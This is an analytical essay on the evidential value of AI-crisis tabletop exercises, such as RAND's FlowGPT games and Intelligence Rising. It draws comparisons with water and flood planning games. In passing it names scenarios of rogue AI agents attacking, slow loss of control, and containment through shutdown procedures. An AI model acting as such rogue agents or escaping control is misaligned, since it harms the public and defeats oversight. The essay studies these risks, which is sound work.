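*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., July 2026) describes three Day After exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI model called FlowGPT. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government could still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer solved the problem.

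Each country had only one session, so a difference between the French and German results could be due to the country, the players or the conversation that day. Shamir and colleagues sensibly concentrate on concerns that came up in all three sessions. Officials found it awkward to act against a company their own government had funded. They had no reliable way to assess the model's risks and depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time they could have used to respond debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem.

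That last observation records what players did, so it is stronger evidence than a wish. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis. That is a reasonable inference, but no group had such a threshold, and officials who did might have spent just as long arguing about whether the attacks had reached it. A fourth and fifth session could start with a threshold in place.

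The exercises also led to the conclusion that specific, practical information for the most exposed organizations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. This is valid as a report of what the officials thought, but an exercise made up of cabinet members can't show whether hospitals and banks would have acted on the information.

Recommendations from these games tend to begin with players noticing that they lack something and asking for it. The report then lists it as a need. The most useful next step would be to give some groups what earlier groups asked for, since some of it might make much less difference than the players expected.

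### Looking for results that hold across scenarios

A need is better supported when it recurs across different scenarios than when it recurs only across different groups of players in the same scenario. The 13 runs of Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises, held on two continents, allow a rough comparison because their scenarios differ considerably: an attack by rogue agents, a race to AGI and criminal misuse of a commercial model. In all three, officials wanted government to have its own ability to assess advanced AI and better arrangements for working with the companies that build it.

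This is probably the best-supported finding in RAND's published series. But RAND helped design all three games, and each required officials to make technical judgments they couldn't check. A designer looking for an exception could give the government a team of good evaluators who disagree, or who need a month to reach an answer. If officials still relied on the company instead of the evaluators, the case for paying for such a team would be weaker.

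In October 2025, Smith and colleagues and Girven both promised a synthesis across scenarios. The closest so far seems to be Sytsma (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which RAND published in November. It covers 26 games, far more than any of RAND's earlier reports on these games. Sytsma describes the results as what participants "believe necessary" for getting through a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse, which is wording that suits the design. Both scenarios assume that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, so the games can't show how likely that disruption is. They also leave out most of the nine scenarios that Girven counted. RAND doesn't seem to have published a synthesis that compares rogue agents, engineered viruses and economic collapse.

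Evidence from other sources can also strengthen a game's findings. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines five tabletop exercises with a literature review and interviews with practitioners to study how business and civil society could help manage the risks of AI. If an insurer says in an interview that her firm already does something that players proposed in a game, the proposal is plainly feasible. Readers of such a report should check which claims the games support and which depend on the interviews.

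### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

RAND's players discuss a crisis that the designers have already written, whereas players of Intelligence Rising can change what happens. They race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

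Players form teams that usually represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. In a turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies. It doesn't know what the other teams have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator works out the results using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Dice settle many uncertain outcomes, including whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe.

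Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a structured procedure to collect the recollections of three senior facilitators, rather than analyzing recordings of the games. A colleague who had not run any of the games gave each facilitator the forms they had filled in after their own sessions. These forms existed for 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviors kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. They then grouped the answers in a joint session. Listing answers separately is a good precaution because it stops one facilitator from setting the agenda. But all three had helped create the game, had regularly exchanged lessons from it, and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that their reflections aren't independent and that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

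When games share rules and facilitators, a pattern that recurs in dozens of them is unlikely to come from one odd group, but it could easily come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make this easier to check than most designers do, because they print many of the recurring patterns next to the relevant rule.

For example, the paper reports that companies usually move faster than governments can regulate them, and that government players tend to react to problems after they appear. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. On a scale of ten, global stability starts at seven and typically drops to two or three by the fourth turn, mainly because of unresolved AI problems and hostile moves between the United States and China. Players could have prevented some of this, so their failure to do so is still informative. It is evidence that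 government players usually acted late under these rules, but not that real governments can't keep up with AI companies, because the designers assumed how fast the companies would move.

The paper also reports that China can nationalize its AI companies more easily than the United States can, and that this often gives it an advantage. Facilitators required American teams to pass extra checks before nationalizing a company, to represent opposition in Congress or lawsuits. These checks may well be realistic, but the evidence for the difference between the countries then comes from American politics and law, because the game's rules already assumed it.

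Players choose to break agreements, but the facilitator's prompting may contribute. In the few games in which teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one defected. Asking the question reminds every party that cheating is possible, which some teams might never have considered otherwise. Asking it in only half of the games with an agreement would show how much it affects defection.

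The most striking result, which depends less on the rules, is that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew a lot about AI safety. If one team in ten were inclined to wait, at least one would almost certainly have done so in 40 independent games. However, deployment comes at the end of the game, when a team can still win and has little time left to face the consequences. Players in some games paused development earlier, and the facilitators found that this often led to better outcomes. A designer could test whether the ending affects the choice to deploy by telling some groups that play will continue for two more turns after deployment.

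Some other findings mostly show what the players believed. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams often sat together and planned as one, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate. Most sessions took place in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and players tended to be young, well educated and interested in AI risk. Their behavior is evidence of how such people imagine China. Predicting what Beijing would do requires other sources, or at least players who have worked with Chinese officials.

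Gruetzemacher and colleagues accurately describe their analysis as concerning a "simulated environment", but their recommendations go beyond it. For instance, they suggest that governments explore nationalization early because regulation may not be enough. The idea can come from the games, but the argument for it has to rest on what is known about companies, courts and governments.

In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into ways of governing advanced AI, but the paper leaves out the games that used it. Comparing those games with the other 43 would help explain why government players were slow to act. If they acted earlier with the policy tree, their slowness without it may have had more to do with having to invent policies from scratch than with the speed of the companies. The designers could also publish the post-game forms' rankings for the 17 games, in which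 facilitators ranked how prominent 11 themes were, including espionage and international agreements. Readers could then check what "often" and "most games" mean in the paper.

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that the geopolitical situation would still look familiar by the end. They later found that the faster pace was closer to reality. This is a good reason to include futures that designers think are too extreme, but it doesn't make the game's other assumptions more accurate.

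### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, invites groups on its *About Us* page to run its tabletop exercise themselves or have the project run it for them. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a session in Montréal, describes a role-play that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. Participants play the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team and other roles while AI progress speeds up month by month.

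The design is therefore reasonably clear, but the results are not. The project doesn't seem to have published a report that gives the number of runs, describes the players and compares what happened. The available evidence is mostly accounts by individual players, such as Steven Adler's. These can be quite useful for finding moves nobody had thought of, but a reader can't tell whether a move was typical. People are also more likely to write about a dramatic session than a dull one.

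The AI Futures Project says its writers composed *AI 2027* one period at a time, scrapped the first complete version and started again, without trying to reach a particular ending. That counts in the scenario's favor. But the exercise announced in Montréal assumes that progress accelerates, so a session in which events overwhelm the government shows how players cope with rapid progress and is not evidence that progress will be rapid.

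Other groups have begun to adapt the exercise. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how its organizers ran it once unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare, with roles for meat producers, makers of alternative proteins and animal advocates. Their version had four rounds and took three hours, and they describe their forecast as amateur. RAND's repeated runs mostly lack such a change of scenario. But this version also changed the roles and the subject, so comparing it with the original would reveal little about any single assumption. If the AI Futures Project asked everyone who runs the exercise to return a one-page form with the starting assumptions, the AI's goals, the main moves and the ending, it could soon have a collection worth analyzing.

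### What the games varied and what they support

| Game | Runs | What changed between runs | What stayed the same | Claims the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Players; small edits to the scenario | The attack, the AI culprit and the agents' silence | What these players wanted to know and have when they faced this attack |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Players | China's program and the American company's request | Which beliefs about AGI went with which advice |
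| Viral Uplift | 10 | Players | An accidental release that causes a pandemic | What players gave priority to when facing a pandemic |
| European exercises | 3 | Country and players together | FlowGPT, then an open-weight rival | Concerns that officials in all three sessions shared |
| RAND's economic games | 26 | Players; two scenarios | Profound economic disruption caused by AI | What participants thought necessary to get through such a disruption |
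| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Players, their moves and the dice | The core rules and a pool of three facilitators | What tended to happen under these rules, as the facilitators remember it |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | No published total | Players and the AI's goals; the scenario in some adaptations | Rapid AI progress in the standard version | That a particular move or outcome is worth investigating |

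## Objections, replies and evidence that the approach helps

Even when a game report claims only what the game's design supports, a reader may still doubt that exploratory games are worth running. Some doubts concern the logic of the method, and others concern whether officials make better decisions after taking part. On the second question, the most useful evidence comes from water managers in California and flood planners in New Zealand, not from AI crisis games.

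### Whether choosing the cases is already a forecast

Robust decision making is supposed to work without agreed probabilities, but someone must still decide which cases are plausible enough to include. Bayesian critics, who express all uncertainty as probability, regard this choice as an implicit forecast. It gives weight only to the included cases, so in their view the designer should state the weights. They can also cite Abraham Wald, who showed in the 1940s that, under fairly general conditions, any decision rule worth using is one that some set of probabilities would recommend. A committee that chooses isolation is therefore acting as if severe crises were fairly likely, whether or not anyone wrote down a number.

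In the invented containment game, adding one unlikely case can reverse the advice. The largest regret was 30 for isolation and 80 for containment, so a committee that wanted to limit its worst mistake chose isolation. Suppose an official now adds a false alarm during a heat wave, in which isolation causes a loss of 110 because it shuts down hospital cooling systems, while containment causes a loss of 10. The largest regret for isolation rises to 100, so the same committee should switch to containment, even if everyone in the room thinks this case has only one chance in a hundred of happening.

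In this example, at least, the Bayesians have the stronger argument, because adding the heat-wave case barely changes the calculation for a committee that uses probabilities. Giving that case a 1 percent probability raises the break-even probability of a severe crisis from 27.3 to 27.9 percent.

Most practitioners of robust decision making accept that probabilities matter, but don't want to start by asking for them. In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes describes a car manufacturer that had to choose among six product programs, with about a billion dollars at stake. The right choice depended on consumer taste, exchange rates, the price of oil and many other factors, and each program's supporters had their own story about the future. Bankes thought it practically impossible to get the staff to provide a probability distribution over so many factors, and they would have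 slanted their answers toward the program they wanted. His team instead mapped each program's regret over a range of production costs and sales volumes. Staff from different departments could then point to the part of the map that worried them.

Lempert (2020) likewise argues that scenarios should be a result of the analysis instead of an input to it. Analysts introduce probabilities at the end, on a map that shows which choice suits which expectations.

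Asking late can bias the estimates, though. An official who favors containment and has already seen the break-even figure knows that an answer of "20 percent" supports that choice and "30 percent" doesn't. The staff can reduce the temptation to shade the estimate by describing the failure regions, collecting written estimates, and only then showing what each strategy costs.

The critics are right that including a case involves a judgment about likelihood, but that judgment is much coarser than a forecast. People who put the chance of worldwide spread at 5 and 40 percent can agree that the case is worth playing. But assigning probabilities later can't make up for leaving a case out, so designers should report which cases they considered and rejected, why they rejected them, and whether any would have changed the advice.

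### When games share a false assumption

When several different games lead to the same finding, it is unclear whether their agreement counts as evidence. Philosophers of biology have long asked the same question about models. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Richard Levins (1966) accepted that every tractable model of a population contains false simplifications. He recommended building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He used three quite different models, for example, to argue that species in uncertain environments tend to evolve broad niches.

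Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) replied in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. If biologists know that one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, Orzack and Sober saw no reason why agreement should make the result more credible. The models may agree only because of something they share. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means to call models "independent", and worried that Levins was offering a way to confirm a claim without observing anything.

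Levins answered the same year, in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, by separating the part that all the models share, *C*, from the parts that vary, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. If *C* leads to result *R* when combined with each of the *V*s, and the *V*s cover all the possibilities, then *C* leads to *R* by itself. The argument is sound, but it establishes only that *R* holds if *C* does, so biologists still have to check *C* by observation.

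For AI crisis games, *C* might be that agents spread within days, that officials meet as a committee, and that the government depends on AI companies for technical facts. RAND's games about rogue agents, a race to AGI and criminal misuse all led officials to ask for their own means of assessing advanced AI. This agreement supports the conditional claim that if officials depend on companies for technical facts, they will want a second opinion in several types of crisis. It doesn't show that officials would depend on companies so heavily in a real crisis.

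Shared assumptions quickly limit the value of more games, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim about officials has an even chance of being true. If it is true, every game will show the expected pattern. If it is false, each game still has a 30 percent chance of showing the pattern. If three independent games all show it, the probability that the claim is true rises to 1/(1 + 0.3³), or about 97 percent.

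Now add a one-in-four chance that something in the common design produces the pattern in every game, whatever officials are really like. The probability after three games is

1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3³) ≈ 79 percent,

and a hundred more games would raise it only to 80 percent. The designers can get past that limit only by changing what the games have in common.

The findings from Intelligence Rising rest on the recollections of facilitators who had helped create the game, so an outside group could run a few sessions and write its own account. RAND could invite someone who thinks loss of control is implausible to write a scenario with the same roles. RAND's *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* recommends using a family of models and games that differ in detail, data and perspective, so that analysts can check each against the others. Analysts could also check a finding against interviews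 or records of real cyber incidents, which have much less in common with the games than another session would.

Games have an advantage over Levins's models here because their results are partly observations of people, so agreement between games isn't purely a comparison of theories. The objection is still serious for the scenario and the umpire's rulings, and fairly serious for players from the same professional circle. Disagreement between games can be more useful than agreement. If officials ask for something different in the skeptic's version, the designers have found an assumption that affects the answer.

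### What could count against an exploratory game

In spring 1982, as a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands, RAND analysts who distrusted combat simulations challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war. Their colleagues declined, saying the simulations existed to give insight. The skeptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

Designers of AI crisis games can expect the same challenge. They can say they never predicted a scenario that doesn't happen, but they will probably mention that they gamed one that does. They shouldn't do both, so a critic can fairly ask what result or event would make them withdraw a finding.

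Bankes and Gillogly gave a useful answer in *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994). They argued that since nobody can validate the model in exploratory work, researchers have to validate the research strategy, which consists of how they specify the ensemble, sample from it, and draw conclusions from the results. Each of these can fail, and in a game the failures are fairly concrete.

The ensemble fails if an engineer shows that the finding depends on a case that couldn't happen, or if someone produces a plausible case outside the ensemble that reverses the finding. Sampling fails if the designers played only cases that favored their conclusion, or if new groups playing the same case act quite differently. The reasoning fails if the finding would have appeared whatever the players did.

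A study that passes all these tests is sound, but it may still be irrelevant if the world it explores differs from the real one. Some parts of a game therefore need checking against real evidence. Engineers can test whether software survives when operators cut a data center's links. Investigators' records can show how long attribution took in past attacks. After a real AI incident, researchers can compare what officials asked for with what players asked for in a similar game. If officials never needed the back channel or the playbook that every group of players wanted, the designers should reconsider their list.

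Forecasts can help with this even though the game isn't a forecast. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, connects scenarios to questions with definite answers. When an answer is surprising or contradicts a key assumption, the analysts re-examine the scenario. A designer of the containment game could ask whether three large cloud companies will have publicly tested a shutdown procedure by the end of 2027. If they have, cases in which those companies have no procedure become less important, and the designer might drop those cases from the next runs.

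A single surprising answer wouldn't refute a conditional claim such as "without a tested procedure, containment fails," but it would affect how much anyone should care about it. This is a weaker test than a forecaster faces, and I don't think a designer can make it as strong while the crisis remains hypothetical. "It is not a prediction" is a good reply to someone who complains that robots haven't attacked Los Angeles, but it doesn't answer an engineer who says the attack is impossible or a statistician who says four groups are too few.

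### Imagined crises and judged probability

People who spend two hours in a scenario may come to think it more likely, even if they are told repeatedly in the report that it isn't a forecast. Psychologists have found similar effects for decades. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people just before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the other group did, although neither group had learned anything new about the voters.

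Imagining can affect behavior as well. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter had some residents imagine themselves enjoying cable television, while others only heard about its advantages. When a company later offered the service, about 47 percent of the first group subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of the second.

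Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, but those who struggled to imagine the vague ones thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

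Among AI scenarios, drones attacking a city are easy to picture, while a slow loss of control, in which officials gradually stop checking what their AI systems recommend, is much harder. A muddled session about loss of control could leave players less worried than before. If both effects carry over to games, a program of games could distort officials' sense of which dangers are likely, as well as of how likely danger is overall.

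One reply is that officials already neglect rare disasters, so some extra vividness may correct that error. Andrew Parker, a behavioral scientist at RAND, said in a talk summarized in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023) that concrete scenarios can draw attention to unlikely events with grave consequences, but can also mislead decision makers into thinking those events likelier than they are. He added that people may find a scenario less threatening, and explore new options more readily, when it is presented as a possibility rather than a prediction. That is a good reason to use such wording, but it doesn't show that the wording stops the scenario from changing their probability estimates.

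A better remedy may be to have people imagine more than one ending. Hirt and Markman (1995) found in *Multiple Explanation* that people who explained how one outcome might happen became biased toward it, and that explaining a plausible alternative reduced the bias. A facilitator could use the last 15 minutes of a session to have players explain how an ordinary criminal gang might have carried out the same first-turn attack. Exploratory design has an advantage over a single dramatic story here, if players see more than one of its cases.

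Nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is for experienced officials in an AI crisis game. The experiments mostly used short exercises with students or members of the public. But the effect wouldn't need to be large to matter. In the containment example, an official whose estimate of the chance of a severe crisis rises from 20 to 30 percent during the game has crossed the break-even point and should now favor isolation.

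Such a change might be reasonable if the official learned something during play. To separate learning from vividness, organizers could randomly assign half the participants to read the same facts in a dry memo instead of playing, and ask everyone for estimates before and after. If the players' estimates rise much more than the readers', the story or the discussion caused the extra rise. Until somebody does this, sponsors shouldn't use players' post-session estimates as expert forecasts.

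### The Inland Empire water workshops

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected to add up to 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan relied on taking more groundwater and recycling much more wastewater, and assumed the climate would stay roughly the same. RAND used a computer model to test the plan, then held four workshops with the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the process so that researchers can refine it.

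The first three workshops compared three ways of presenting uncertainty: a few traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and scenario discovery. The traditional scenarios combined each of two climates with the agency either meeting or missing its plan's goals. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) reports no shortages in the slightly warmer and wetter climate. In the hotter and drier one, shortages occurred in 19 percent of years if the agency met its goals and in 42 percent if it missed them.

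For scenario discovery, the researchers ran the plan through 200 cases and counted a case as a failure if total costs exceeded $3.75 billion, 20 percent above the expected figure. The plan failed in about 120. Three conditions together accounted for 70 percent of the failures: a large drop in rainfall, a strong effect of climate change on imported water, and less water seeping into the ground. If the agency monitored its reserves and took further steps when they fell too low, failures dropped to 30.

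Participants agreed strongly that scenario discovery gave them results they could use in planning, but agreed only somewhat that the traditional scenarios did. They rated the two equally for showing how to improve the plan. They disagreed strongly that scenario discovery was easy to explain to decision makers. The four traditional scenarios had already given the agency much of the information it needed, which is mildly encouraging for game designers, who will never have 200 runs. However, the larger set of runs did more to start a discussion of adaptive strategies.

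After the fourth workshop, 35 percent of participants said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious, 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75 percent thought its planners were better able to cope. Lempert counts these shifts as a success. They may well be, but the 40 percent is a slight concern, because experiments have found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely.

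RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) says that rainfall declined in all 200 cases. Climate models suggested that winter rainfall was more likely to decrease than increase, but an increase of about 10 percent was possible, and the plan did well in wetter futures. Adding 100 wetter cases with no failures would have cut the failure rate from 60 to 40 percent without any change in the climate or the plan. Participants who saw a chart of mostly failures could easily have read it as a forecast, but they could also have learned, correctly, that the region would probably get drier. The surveys can't distinguish these effects, because no group received the same climate facts without the chart.

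The comparison between plans depends less on which cases the analysts include than the failure rate does. If both versions of the plan succeed in every wetter case, adding more of those cases lowers the failure rate, but updating the plan still cuts the number of failures from 120 to 30.

Lempert reports that the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in water efficiency right away and to monitor and adapt later. No published AI crisis game has documented that kind of influence on a real decision. How much the analysis mattered is hard to say, because the agency had a financial reason to invest regardless of what it believed about the climate. According to RAND, the agency itself estimated that many local measures, including efficiency, would be cheaper in the future than imported water. There is also no similar agency that went through the same planning without the workshops. And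 lower simulated costs through 2040 don't establish that actual costs would be lower, since the researchers used the same model to find the plan's weaknesses and to score the remedies.

### A flood game in New Zealand

The New Zealand case is closer to AI crisis games because people played a game. Planners there wanted to use dynamic adaptive pathways planning, in which an authority maps out several sequences of measures and moves from one to another as conditions change. For example, a council might raise its riverbanks now and agree in advance on the flood level at which it would start buying out nearby homes.

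Victoria University of Wellington's *Game changer* describes how Judy Lawrence, a researcher there, led a project to adapt the Dutch institute Deltares's Sustainable Delta Game for New Zealand. She and Marjolijn Haasnoot added local scenarios for rainfall, drought and sea level, and changed the available policies to fit the country's institutions. Players chose policies and then dealt with the consequences under an uncertain climate. In slides for EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners, Lawrence presented pathways planning as knowing what to expect and what the next step could be, rather than as prediction.

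Lawrence and Haasnoot (2016), in *What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning*, studied the game's role in a real decision about flood risk. The Greater Wellington Regional Council was completing protection works on the Hutt River and had a legal duty to consider the effects of climate change. A knowledge broker, who works between researchers and officials, facilitated the game as part of a four-phase intervention. The council then used pathways planning for the river, and the government later included the method in its national guidance on coastal hazards.

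This is good evidence that a game can be part of a process that changes how officials plan, but much weaker evidence of the game's own effect. The council received the game, the broker's help and the researchers' attention together, and it was already looking for a way to deal with climate change. Comparing it with a council that had a broker but no game would have shown more. Lawrence and Haasnoot also helped create what they studied, so theirs isn't an outside evaluation.

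It is still unclear whether adopting adaptive planning makes people safer. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) reviews ten years of practice in New Zealand, where planners have applied the method in a wide range of settings, but it still describes a gap between knowing about likely impacts and taking concrete action before they arrive. A council can map its pathways well and still put off the first expensive step. Any improvement in safety might take decades to observe, although researchers could get an earlier indication by running the old and new plans through the same simulated floods.

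*Gaming the unknown*, a smaller study, surveyed 55 university students before and after a game in which they planned for a region over five decades and faced environmental and political shocks. Afterward, their idea of uncertainty had broadened to include political change and trouble carrying out plans, and they were more in favor of flexible strategies. But a game full of shocks rewards flexibility, so the students may only have learned what works in that game. They also had little reason to notice that a real authority that keeps its options open may confuse residents and builders who need a firm decision.

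### Testing whether a game improves decisions

None of this evidence compares the quality of decisions made with and without an exploratory game. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used behavioral experiments and interviews with decision makers to evaluate scenario discovery. Researchers could study AI crisis games experimentally too.

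Suppose an agency recruits 24 groups of officials and analysts. Half play two versions of the containment game, in which the same attack has different causes, and the other half spend the same two hours discussing a written briefing with the same facts. A month later, all 24 groups face a new crisis written by designers who didn't work on the first game. Judges who don't know which groups played then score each response against criteria fixed beforehand, such as whether the group noticed that its main assumption had failed and how long it took to change course.

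With 12 groups on each side, such a trial would reliably detect only a fairly large benefit of a little over one standard deviation in the groups' scores. It would need 48 sessions, or about 1,300 player-hours at RAND's usual rate, slightly less than RAND's program used in its first year or so. Success in a second simulated crisis wouldn't guarantee success in a real one. Still, if groups that had played did no better than groups that had read a memo, sponsors would have a good reason to use memos instead of games.
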